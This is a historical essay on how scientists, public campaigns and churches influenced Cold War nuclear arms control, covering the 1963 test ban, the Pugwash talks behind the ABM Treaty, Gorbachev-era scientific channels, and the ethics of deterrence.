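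The Moscow talks took ten days. According to Realtime1960s' *Agreement reached on nuclear test ban*, the Western delegates could not persuade the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to accept international inspections of suspicious tremors. The three governments therefore left underground tests out of the ban.

### The baby teeth

In a popular version of the story, told in The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014), a study of radioactivity in children's teeth "ultimately persuaded" Kennedy to sign the treaty. Mangano's *Incisors in the heartland* (2011) adds that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times more strontium-90 in their teeth than those born in 1950, and that the physician Eric Reiss presented the study's results to the Senate.

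In December 1958 the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information and scientists at Washington University began openly collecting milk teeth, with help from schools, dentists and churches. The Atomic Energy Commission had earlier gathered more than 1,500 human tissue samples in secret, many from dead children whose parents had not consented. Each tooth donor got a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". A laboratory crushed the teeth, grouped them by type, birth date and whether the child had been bottle-fed, and measured the strontium-90 per gram of calcium. Alvarez and Mangano write that the organisers deliberately combined research with a political movement against the arms race.

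Eric Reiss's wife Louise, also a physician, ran the study and published its first major results in late 1961, in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*. She used 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960 and showed that teeth gave accurate information about strontium-90 in bone. The strontium-90 in the incisors of bottle-fed children rose from 0.188 picocuries per gram of calcium for those born in late 1951 to 0.588, about three times as much, for those born in late 1954. A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, a unit of radioactivity.

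Nobody could have found a fiftyfold increase by 1963. Children usually begin to lose their front teeth at about six, so those born in 1963 kept theirs until the end of the decade. In the early 1970s, Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* reported a peak of 10.6 picocuries in the incisors of children born around the end of 1963. That is 56 times Louise Reiss's figure for 1951, so Mangano's number is about right, but the finding came years too late to influence the treaty. A 1963 paper by Rosenthal showed a sevenfold increase from children born in 1951 to those born in 1957, as Alvarez and Mangano note.

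The claim about Eric Reiss's testimony is also doubtful. Alvarez and Mangano write that he told the Senate in August 1963 that the build-up of fallout in humans was a critical reason to support the treaty. He did testify that month, but his eight-member group addressed its written statement (Blumenthal, Commoner and colleagues, 1963) to a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses of Congress. The subcommittee's hearings (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Fallout, Radiation Standards, and Countermeasures*, 1963) were separate from the treaty hearings (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963), though they took place in the same weeks.

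The group studied radioactive iodine in milk near the Nevada test site. Official monitors had measured radiation from the ground and the air and generally found it within the safety limits. Blumenthal and colleagues objected that cows ate contaminated grass, children drank the milk, and the iodine collected in the children's thyroids. Milk from a pasture just within the limit twelve hours after a test could give a child's thyroid 175 to 1,200 rads, while the limit for radiation workers was 30 rads a year. The group expected about one in 285 children who received 100 rads to develop thyroid cancer. Reiss estimated that some 3,000 children had received excessive doses, which might lead to ten to twelve cases.

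The committee's summary and recommendations asked for better monitoring and medical follow-up, and mentioned neither baby teeth nor the treaty. The committee found that at least seven underground tests had also leaked radioactivity, which was awkward for the treaty's supporters. Its journal repeated this finding in *Local Fallout*, the published version of the testimony. The committee had given Congress extensive testimony on worldwide fallout before, so senators may well have heard about the teeth in some other way. But Reiss's statement of August 1963 does not support the story that he won over the Senate with them.

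Senators had more current data on strontium-90 in milk than in teeth. In August 1963 the Public Health Service announced that the level in milk had risen from 14 to 26 picocuries per litre in a year. The official guideline was 200. The Harvard Crimson editorial *Relevant Information* urged senators to consider the increase.

The baby tooth study's organisers sent their results to Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who discussed them with the president. Wiesner recalled that Kennedy looked "very sad" when he learned that rain brought fallout to the ground. Yet in April 1962, five months after Louise Reiss published her paper, Kennedy resumed testing in the atmosphere. He cared about fallout, but keeping up with Soviet testing mattered more to him at the time. Once he needed to win support for a treaty, he made full use of the fallout issue. CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby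 Teeth* (2022) quotes his warning about children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood".

Barry Commoner, the biologist who led the campaign, believed that informed citizens had won over a Senate full of cold warriors. He recalled that parents sent senators a great many letters and "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'". But Commoner was judging his own campaign, and Harris's poll suggests that the letter-writers were not typical. It found 73 percent in favour of a ban, but only 10 percent of the public gave reducing fallout as the reason. More people named ending tests in general or reducing the risk of nuclear war. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the poll, which suggests that Kennedy's party thought the overall figure would help the treaty.

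### Teller, the Senate and the deterrent

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. It would have failed if fifteen of its supporters had voted against it. The outcome had looked less certain in August, when senators heard scientists contradict one another about whether the treaty was safe.

Teller was the best-known scientist to oppose the treaty. He argued that the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 had probably given Moscow a decisive lead and that Khrushchev wanted to stop the United States from catching up. He also thought that the United States needed atmospheric tests to perfect a missile defence. In his worst case, the Soviet Union would build such a defence, abandon the treaty in a day and carry out hundreds of explosions in a week to check that it worked. If the tests succeeded, he said, "they will have won the world".

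Other weapons experts answered him with technical and military arguments. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, testified that the hard parts of missile defence were finding and hitting the warheads, and that these had little to do with nuclear testing. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the United States led in numbers of missiles and in most kinds of warhead, and that the treaty would "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". The federation's newsletter lists the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and two former senior science officials among the treaty's supporters. Even the federation's witnesses talked about missile defence and influencing Soviet policy.

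The historian Paul Rubinson argued in *Diplomatic History* in 2011 that scientists gained influence over the test ban only by upholding the nuclear deterrent. His later book, *Redefining Science*, goes further, arguing that the US government ultimately withstood the antinuclear scientists, treating science as a technical aid to national security and dismissing moral objections to the bomb as "emotional". Dissent had already hurt J. Robert Oppenheimer, whose career as an adviser ended in 1954 after he recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

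The terms on which the Senate approved the treaty support Rubinson. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, backed it on conditions that included extensive underground testing, strong weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric testing. Kennedy promised to meet their concerns, and his administration planned to expand underground testing. William Fulbright, who led the case for ratification, assured his colleagues in the Senate debate on the *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that "It is not a ban-the-bomb treaty".

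Wittner's evidence is about an earlier stage. In 1958, before any treaty text existed, Eisenhower and Dulles worried about world opinion, which Pauling and others who rejected the deterrent had helped to form. Rubinson is persuasive about which scientists officials would listen to on weapons and verification, but "only" is too strong if it also covers influence through the public. Pauling could make testing politically damaging without getting officials to consider his views on disarmament. Officials then took advice on limiting that damage from people like Brown. The two historians still disagree about the treaty's significance. Wittner regards it as a turning point that the disarmament campaign produced, whereas in Rubinson's account, a government that intended to keep its arsenal got a treaty it could accept.

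### Why the treaty left out underground tests

Eisenhower had offered Khrushchev a partial ban, covering only atmospheric tests, as early as April 1959. In August 1962 the United States and Britain put forward two draft treaties, one covering all tests and one exempting underground tests. The partial version needed no inspectors in the Soviet Union. Brown told the Senate that nobody could count on hiding an atmospheric test of more than one kiloton, and that existing methods could detect a 10-kiloton explosion in space up to 100 million kilometres away.

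Campaigners had some influence on this outcome, though most of them did not want it. Pauling had asked for an end to all tests, but the most effective public argument against testing was that it poisoned children, and governments could largely meet that argument by testing underground. Wittner observes that popular pressure for a complete ban declined once fallout was no longer a major public concern. The stations proposed by Pugwash were meant to verify a ban on underground tests, so they were not needed under the final treaty, which allowed such tests. Gronlund credits Pugwash with laying the groundwork for the treaty. That may be true of its personal contacts, but its main technical proposal was for a wider ban, on which the governments failed to agree.

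Teller lost the vote but arguably had more effect on the treaty's scope than the scientists who beat him. His cavity theory gave opponents of a complete ban a respectable reason to doubt any monitoring system, and even arms control supporters such as Bethe felt bound to defend the theory. Even without Teller, the United States would probably have asked for inspections and the Soviet Union would probably have resisted them. The 1959 dispute over earthquakes would have been enough to prevent an agreement.

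### Why it came in 1963

The Soviet Union rejected a partial test ban in 1959 and again in 1962, but on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept one. Any explanation of why the ban came in 1963 must therefore account for his change of mind. Western protest is an unlikely reason, since it had been as strong in 1958.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better explanation for the treaty. Barth credits it with moving both sides to make a concentrated effort after years of fruitless talks. The Kennedy administration offered the Senate at least five possible Soviet motives: fear of nuclear war, the cost of armaments, concern about the spread of nuclear weapons, confidence that existing Soviet weapons were good enough, and a wish to show that peaceful coexistence worked better than China's harder line. Neither fallout nor world opinion was among them. The administration was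 addressing suspicious senators and had reason to stress Soviet self-interest, but its account fits the events. The Soviet Union had just completed two large series of tests, and its talks with China were breaking down in Moscow in July 1963, the same month the treaty was negotiated there.

Macmillan's persistence helped turn this opportunity into a meeting. He faced a strong disarmament movement at home, so some public pressure may have reached Kennedy through him. Cousins and John XXIII also deserve modest credit. In the spring of 1963 Khrushchev felt that the Americans had tricked him over inspections, and a trusted visitor who could explain the misunderstanding may have kept him from giving up. Cousins and the pope may have brought the talks forward by some months, but the evidence does not show that the talks would have failed without them.

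### Whether there would have been a treaty anyway

Scientists' strongest claim to influence is that there was a test ban at all. If they had not measured fallout and explained its effects, most people would have seen atmospheric testing as just another military exercise, and Eisenhower would have had less reason to fear world opinion. This matches Knopf's finding that protest can put one kind of arms control at the top of the agenda. Bundy and Wiesner, who served under Kennedy, also gave outside opinion the main credit.

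But the two governments had their own motives. Jacobson and Stein observe that, as the Soviet stockpile grew, American officials saw more need to control nuclear weapons, whether or not they thought control was likely, and that the prospect of more nuclear states alarmed them further. Cameron also sees the treaty as a way for the superpowers to protect their joint dominance. These interests could have produced some agreement in the 1960s without any protest. It is less clear that the first agreement would have been a ban on atmospheric tests, because these interests did not make reducing fallout more urgent than, say, limiting missiles. The churches' part in creating that urgency is harder to establish, since Schweitzer and the pope mostly drew more attention to a danger that scientists had identified.

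France and China refused to sign, which shows how much depended on a government's own interests. Both faced the same scientific evidence and much the same world opinion as the three nuclear powers that signed, but their weapons programmes were younger. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

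## Scientists' private contacts with Moscow

Fallout frightened millions of people, so scientists who opposed nuclear testing could appeal to the public. It was harder to explain why a weapon that shot down incoming missiles might make nuclear war more likely. In the 1960s a group of American scientists made that argument privately to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences and smaller related meetings. Participants on both sides later credited these talks with helping to produce the ABM Treaty of 1972. In the 1980s a new generation of scientists revived the contacts, and some of the Soviet participants turned out to be advising Mikhail Gorbachev.

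### Why missile defence looked dangerous

Suppose each of two rivals has 1,000 missiles and could destroy 900 of the other's by striking first. The victim could still fire 100 back, which should be enough to deter an attack. But if the attacker has a defence that can stop 100 missiles, it might hope to escape retaliation. The same defence would stop only a tenth of a full-scale attack, so it would help a state that strikes first much more than one that waits, and in a crisis each side would have a reason to fire first.

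Defences also encourage both sides to build more missiles, because adding missiles is usually the cheapest way to overwhelm a defence. In this example, a state that wanted to land 100 missiles after a surprise attack would now need 200 to survive it, and so a force of 2,000. It would have to plan for this even if it only suspected the defence worked. Something similar happened in practice. According to the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, the Soviet Union eventually deployed 64 interceptors around Moscow, and the United States added thousands of warheads by fitting several to each missile.

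### Persuading the Soviet scientists

American scientists worked out this argument among themselves before taking it to Pugwash. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalled presenting a paper on the dangers of putting missile defences around cities. His co-authors were Carl Kaysen, who had just stepped down as McGeorge Bundy's deputy in the White House, and Jack Ruina, who ran or had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They showed it to the Soviet delegation first, as a courtesy.

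In January 1964 the head of that delegation, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was deeply sceptical. He was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* describes him as "a very powerful figure". He was more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans. Accounts of his views vary, and the claim that the meetings changed his mind comes from two Americans who talked to him before and after. Von Hippel remembers a similar shift in the wider group, whose Soviet members at first said that defence was good and offence bad, but slowly changed their minds.

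Much of the persuasion took place outside the main conferences. Millionshchikov and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led a smaller offshoot of Pugwash called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. The National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, holds the record of one meeting, at which the Americans proposed to start with technologies that could destabilise the strategic balance, including missile defence. Their delegation included Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, who would later negotiate with Moscow for President Nixon.

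The evidence that Americans persuaded at least some Soviet scientists is strong, but the evidence on whether those scientists would have changed their minds anyway is a little weaker. They could read the same argument in American journals, but the journals discussed American interests, whereas a trusted colleague could explain why limits would also benefit the Soviet Union. Some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash came to oppose missile defence through reading and reflection. In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista describes them as unusually independent thinkers, which suggests that most of their colleagues needed the meetings.

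### From the scientists to the Soviet leadership

There is much less evidence of what the Soviet scientists then told their government. In *Arms control physics*, von Hippel writes that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, helped to persuade it. Both were well placed to do so, because Soviet scientists at Pugwash had personal and institutional links to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to the small group around him who decided arms control policy. But historians have found hardly any record of a scientist directly advising these leaders against missile defence. Because the Soviet government was so secretive, this does not show that such conversations never took place.

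Evangelista therefore relies on evidence of opportunity and timing. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group in December 1967. At a conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their disagreement caught the attention of political leaders. A KGB agent who attended Pugwash could also have reported to them. In the same period, the Soviet government began to argue, in public and in talks with the Americans, that defences were destabilising. This makes it likely that the leaders knew the argument, though they may have adopted American language only to show they were willing to negotiate.

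Even if the scientists did reach the leadership, it may have agreed to limits for other reasons. Brezhnev wanted an arms agreement with Washington. Soviet projects had failed, and internal assessments had judged an effective defence unworkable. A government that no longer expected its defences to work would lose little by giving them up, whether or not it thought them destabilising. The leadership could also have heard the strategic argument from American officials, who made it before and during the official talks. Evangelista thinks that enough misplaced optimism about the technology survived in Moscow for the scientists' argument to be decisive. The available evidence does not favour either explanation.

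Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the Americans changed Soviet scientists' minds, a 70 percent chance that those scientists then got the argument to the leadership, and a 50 percent chance that the leadership would have refused strict limits without it. Multiplying these gives about a 32 percent chance that the scientists made the difference. The figures are illustrative, but they show that the talks could have been an impressive success and still probably not have decided the outcome.

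The United States also had to accept limits. In 1967 President Johnson decided to deploy a missile defence against the advice of his science advisers. The long-range interceptors carried nuclear warheads about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Pentagon chose to base them in the suburbs of major cities. Residents protested. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) describes how two senior government advisers, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, then published an article in *Scientific American* on the decoys and other tricks that could defeat the system. This gave members of Congress who had heard from worried residents technical reasons to object. The Nixon administration moved the interceptors away from the cities, but the Senate still approved funding for the first two sites only with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The administration then decided to use the system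 as a bargaining chip.

The treaty allowed each country two interceptor sites, reduced to one in 1974. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, these limits were much tighter than Kissinger intended in 1969, when he and Nixon wanted a system to stop small or accidental attacks and protect American missile silos. American scientists thus helped change their own government's position through a public campaign, and their private talks can explain only the Soviet side of the agreement. The treaty improved relations between the two governments more than it changed what they built, since by 1972 neither was close to deploying a defence against a full-scale attack.

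### Gorbachev's testing moratorium

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that aimed to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" and that critics called Star Wars. A committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about missile defence. von Hippel (2013) recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that the federation, which he then chaired, replied that it had not. Its director, Jeremy Stone, who had travelled to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for the ABM Treaty, drafted the reply. In November 1983 a federation delegation went to Moscow to talk.

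The Soviet committee's chairman, Yevgeny Velikhov, was a fusion physicist who had often visited Princeton. Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had been his mentors, and by von Hippel's account he inherited positions from both. The Americans hoped that he and his colleagues had influence but did not know whether they did. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3*, von Hippel (2021) admits that the Americans had never heard of Gorbachev. After Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, they learned that Velikhov was one of his advisers. The channel became far more valuable because of a change of leader that its American participants had neither foreseen nor influenced.

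At the end of July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised to continue the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States joined it. US officials refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished deploying a new generation of warheads while the United States still had to test its own, and that nobody could verify a halt. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* called the offer a political move to embarrass the United States, made after the Soviet Union had completed its tests for the year.

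As a counter-offer, the Reagan administration invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure the force of an American test with their own instruments (Reagan Library, 1985). It opposed a complete ban, but wanted better ways to check compliance with two unratified treaties from the 1970s that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. Better verification could not overcome its objection to a ban, which was that the United States needed a moderate level of testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack (Reagan Library, 1986).

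Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times without getting anything comparable in return. In August 1986, US government analysts of Soviet broadcasts thought that he had aimed his latest extension mainly at Reagan's critics in America and Western Europe. Their report, in the Reagan Library (1986), also noted his unusual efforts to justify the policy to the Soviet public and suggested that he might be under pressure to resume testing. He was under such pressure, and when the moratorium was about to end, a Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman blamed the military, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Plan A-Tests but Make New Offer*.

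### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Velikhov looked for a way to keep the moratorium going. In October 1985, on a bus in Copenhagen after a conference in honour of the physicist Niels Bohr, he asked von Hippel whether a private group might monitor the Soviet halt, since the American government would not. Three interested parties came to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. The Reagan administration was unlikely to let one of them, a seismologist from the US Geological Survey, take part. Another, an international group of legislators, would go ahead only if the United States also stopped testing. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation represented by the physicist Thomas Cochran.

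In July the NRDC's seismologists arrived with about 25 tons of equipment. Working with a Soviet Academy institute, they set up the first of three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. The stations were about 200 kilometres from the site because the Soviet nuclear establishment did not want them too intrusive. To show how sensitive the instruments were, the partners had ten tons of chemical explosive set off at the test site.

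The project went ahead before Gorbachev had discussed it with the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. When he did, several members objected to such one-sided openness, and he questioned whether it should continue. Velikhov told von Hippel, his friend and partner in the project, that he had replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" If Velikhov's account, as relayed by von Hippel, is accurate, private scientists changed a Soviet decision by acting before the government had fully decided.

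The stations added little to what the United States could already detect. *Time* reported that instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect most underground nuclear tests, and in 1979 an array in Norway had picked up a half-kiloton chemical explosion at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometres away, during a large earthquake elsewhere. The stations mattered more because the Soviet government, which had resisted foreign inspectors in the negotiations for the 1963 test ban, had let Americans monitor its main test site without asking for anything similar in Nevada. *Time* suggested that Moscow was being flexible about verification in the hope of a test ban that would hold back SDI, since one proposed weapon, an X-ray laser, would be powered by a nuclear explosion.

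The project had more effect on Congress than on the White House. Congressman Edward Markey displayed the first NRDC seismograph in the House of Representatives, and the House passed a resolution for a one-year joint moratorium if the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory, but the administration resisted. In 1988 the two governments agreed to check the existing limits more closely by letting each side's scientists place instruments in a borehole within tens of metres of the other's nuclear device. That experiment settled an American complaint that Soviet tests had been too large, and the Senate then approved the two treaties from the 1970s. Von Hippel sees the experiment as part of the same opening-up but does not know whether Velikhov was involved.

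In 1992 Congress attached a testing moratorium to a spending bill, and President George H. W. Bush chose not to veto it just before an election. The last American test took place that September. Von Hippel argues that the Kazakh stations contributed to this law by weakening the argument that nobody could verify a ban. They probably helped the ban's supporters in Congress. But by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia had not tested for nearly two years, so Congress had much less reason to fear falling behind.

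### Separating missile cuts from missile defence

Gorbachev's other dispute with Reagan was about SDI. Until 1987 the Soviet Union insisted on a "package" that would settle long-range missiles, medium-range missiles and missile defence together. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders agreed on the goal of nuclear disarmament but not on the first cuts. Gorbachev insisted that the United States stay within the ABM Treaty for ten years, and Reagan would not accept limits on SDI. In a later directive, published by the State Department as *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the package was meant to kill SDI.

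American scientists had suggested a way round this problem well before Reykjavik. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes Jeremy Stone telling his hosts in Moscow in April 1985 that "if both sides go ahead with disarmament, there can be no Star Wars". He meant that Congress and the public would lose interest in an expensive defence once the missiles it was meant to stop were disappearing. The Soviet Union would then get the result it wanted without a promise from Reagan.

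Stone made the case again on 11 February 1987 in the Moscow apartment of Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had become the country's best-known dissident. Gorbachev had recently let him return from almost seven years of internal exile. Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. Days later, at a scientists' forum organised by Velikhov and von Hippel, he argued publicly that SDI would never have much military value and that Gorbachev should stop making missile cuts depend on it. Some Soviet strategists at the forum criticised him heavily. Von Hippel then presented Sakharov's recommendations to Gorbachev and a large audience in the Kremlin. On 26 February the Politburo decided to untie the package.

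The evidence of influence is unusually direct. In his book *Perestroika*, published later that year, Gorbachev wrote that the forum had made "a great impression" on him, and that he had discussed its results with the Politburo before they decided on the compromise. The KGB had also bugged Sakharov's apartment and sent Gorbachev a transcript of part of the conversation. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) describes a copy that von Hippel later obtained, with some passages underlined, perhaps by Gorbachev or for his benefit. But the underlined passages he describes concern the size and weight of Soviet warheads, Soviet reliance on missiles in silos, and an invitation for Sakharov to visit America. The underlining suggests that someone was interested in the conversation, but it doesn't suggest that the argument about SDI changed anyone's mind.

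Others were giving Gorbachev the same advice. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that Kissinger and other visiting Americans told Soviet officials that month that the package was blocking progress. The day before the Politburo met, Gorbachev's close adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum that argued for separate agreements, mainly by analysing opinion in Europe and America. Gorbachev had also begun to soften earlier. Politburo notes from 30 October 1986, described by the National Security Archive, show that he had largely accepted Reagan's position on SDI research within weeks of Reykjavik.

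According to the record of the February meeting, also at the National Security Archive, Gorbachev privately told colleagues that untying the package and cutting 1,000 of the most powerful Soviet missiles would be the biggest step they could take to impress public opinion abroad. This is closer to Yakovlev's argument than to Sakharov's. The forum may have given Gorbachev more confidence or a respectable reason for changing course, but he would probably have done it anyway, perhaps a little later.

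Velikhov's group may have influenced the decision more in the preceding years. In 1983 Velikhov, an expert on powerful lasers, led a critical review of Soviet plans for laser defences. The next year two of his colleagues, Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, led a study that recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy of SDI. Garwin had helped the Soviet scientists understand the weaknesses of the American designs. Gorbachev adopted their view and said that a system to defeat SDI would cost a tenth as much as SDI. Between 1985 and 1987 his government phased out most of the similar Soviet programmes it had inherited. If the scientists' advice was responsible, they persuaded one superpower not to join a new part of the race. But economic pressure also favoured the cheaper option and gave Gorbachev a strong reason to welcome their advice.

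In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated about 2,700 missiles. Reagan kept SDI, but Congress limited it to research and development and rejected the administration's looser reading of the ABM Treaty. George H. W. Bush later attributed the agreement to "peace through strength". Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and two of his senior officials denied that American military power had intimidated them. Their denial is also self-interested, since few politicians would say that an opponent had frightened them into a treaty.

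Von Hippel says the Soviet reformers used him. They needed foreign support for their proposals against opponents at home, and he suspects they chose him to address Gorbachev because his title made him sound like the head of all American scientists. Before von Hippel gave one speech, Kokoshin made sure he would mention "nonoffensive defence", which meant arranging armies so that they could resist an invasion but not easily launch one. In September 1988 von Hippel's group suggested that Moscow withdraw 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Three months later Gorbachev announced a cut of 5,000. In such cases the foreign scientists may have helped the reformers win an internal argument, but they did not have to change Gorbachev's mind.

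### Track II as a method

Supporters of Track II diplomacy usually argue that unofficial participants can explore ideas their governments have not approved, and that repeated meetings can build trust between rivals. The ABM case offers little evidence that such meetings produce new ideas, because the Americans arrived with theirs already formed. It offers more evidence that meetings build trust, but the trust was between scientists. There is no sign that it spread to officials or that the two governments used Pugwash to tell each other about their missile defence plans.

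That trust was hard to build because the Soviet government chose and watched its participants, and at first hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. Soviet scientists had to stay close enough to the official line to keep their places while showing Western colleagues that they were willing to compromise. They managed this over years of frequent contact. Pugwash was also more valuable because almost no other channels existed when it began in 1957. In both the ABM and SDI cases, the Soviet participants had access to the leadership, which was already interested in an agreement. Talks without these advantages should achieve less.

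The ABM case is a famous apparent success, so it cannot show how often Track II talks work. But if a few large successes account for most of the value of such talks, someone deciding whether to fund them can still use the case to learn how large a success can be and how it came about.

Participants wrote much of the favourable evidence. On 24 September 1972 Millionshchikov drafted an internal report for the Soviet Academy on fifteen years of Pugwash. He listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty. Evangelista found the draft in the Academy's archive. The draft is more credible than a speech because Millionshchikov was not addressing the West, but he had led the Soviet delegation and was telling his own Academy that the work had been worthwhile.

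The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the literature on Pugwash in 2019 for a project funded by Open Philanthropy. He reports that people closely involved in negotiating the test ban and the ABM Treaty credited Pugwash directly. He also reports that Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons, and names Velikhov as one of them. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, considered this a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced politics, but noted that he had not examined a detailed case for its impact. Gorbachev's remark is valuable because he made the decisions, but it was also a compliment to the head of Pugwash. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, are more reserved and refer to its "modest impact on world politics".

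If Pugwash helped bring about even one of these treaties, it did so very cheaply. In 1963 the leaders of its American group estimated that they needed $50,000 a year, or about $410,000 in 2019 money, and in most years they got roughly half of that. The group took in $21,000 in 1964 and spent all but $500 of it. By October 1965 it expected to fall $9,000 short. The Ford Foundation then began giving substantial help, at one point about $20,000 a year. These sums leave out the conferences' other costs and the salaries of the scientists who gave their time. Karnofsky was impressed by how much such a small organisation might have achieved, but doubted that donors could find a similar bargain in 2019, because he thought an influential series of conferences between top scientists would by then have little trouble raising $500,000 a year.

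## What the churches changed in the ethics and practice of deterrence

Churches asked whether a government could rightly practise nuclear deterrence at all, while the scientists who discussed missile defence with Soviet colleagues wanted to make it more stable. Deterrence prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation, which during the Cold War would probably have killed tens of millions of civilians. Technical knowledge can't settle whether such a threat is wrong, so officials had less reason to dismiss the clergy as amateurs on this question than on warheads or seismology.

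### Why the threat is a problem

Just war teaching, which Catholics and many Protestants share, allows a country to defend itself but restricts how it fights. Its rule of discrimination forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose harm, even if unintended, is out of proportion to the good they can do. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a worldwide assembly of Catholic bishops, condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities. The World Council of Churches had said much the same four years earlier, according to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*.

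If destroying a city is wrong, then on most accounts it is also wrong to intend to destroy it, even if only in response to an attack. Yet deterrence seems to require such an intention. The political scientist William O'Brien, quoted in Time, argued that it would not work without a credible intention to carry out the threat. A government that accepts both claims seems unable to deter anyone without doing wrong.

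The American archbishop Peter Gerety tacitly accepted a deterrent aimed at cities as long as the United States intended never to use it. Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* objects that such a policy would depend on continuous deception, since Moscow would have to believe otherwise. In November 1976 the American bishops ruled out this kind of bluff by declaring it wrong even to threaten civilian populations, but they did not call on the government to scrap its weapons. Three years later Cardinal John Krol, testifying for them in support of an arms treaty, accepted that the weapons might have prevented nuclear war and called for negotiations to phase out deterrence eventually.

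A government could also aim only at military targets, which was the Reagan administration's answer. This follows the rule of discrimination, but it may still break the rule of proportionality, because many military targets are in or near cities.

### Conditional acceptance and rejection

In June 1982 Pope John Paul II told a United Nations session on disarmament that in current conditions deterrence based on a balance of forces "may still be judged morally acceptable", but only as a step towards progressive disarmament. His approval was temporary because it depended partly on whether the policy was leading to disarmament. He did not explain how progress in arms talks could make it permissible to threaten a forbidden act.

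The American bishops tried to turn his sentence into tests that a citizen could apply to a particular weapon. *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983) gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance. A government could keep nuclear weapons only to prevent others from using theirs, which ruled out plans for fighting and winning a long nuclear war. It should have enough weapons to deter but not seek superiority, and it should judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more likely.

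They also opposed any first use of nuclear weapons and doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited. They stopped short of condemning every conceivable retaliatory use, which left the deterrent some credibility. The least comfortable part of their position was that they accepted a threat they doubted anyone could ever carry out justly.

The United Methodist bishops went further in their 1986 pastoral letter, *In Defense of Creation*, and refused to bless deterrence even as a temporary policy. But they allowed the nuclear states to keep weapons for a limited time while disarming together in agreed stages. In practice, Catholics who accepted deterrence conditionally and Methodists who rejected it both asked governments for mutual, negotiated reductions, and neither group asked Washington to disarm alone.

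In November 2017 Pope Francis condemned the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession", citing the risk of an accident among other reasons. John Paul II had judged deterrence acceptable only as a step towards disarmament. Francis's judgement was stricter, but it arguably follows from the same condition, because deterrence no longer meets it once governments stop taking further steps to disarm.

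### Four years of drafting

In 1980, Bishop Francis Murphy of Baltimore asked the American bishops to address nuclear war, and they appointed a committee under Joseph Bernardin, later the archbishop of Chicago. The committee consulted moral theologians, strategists, protesters and serving officials, and circulated a first draft in June 1982.

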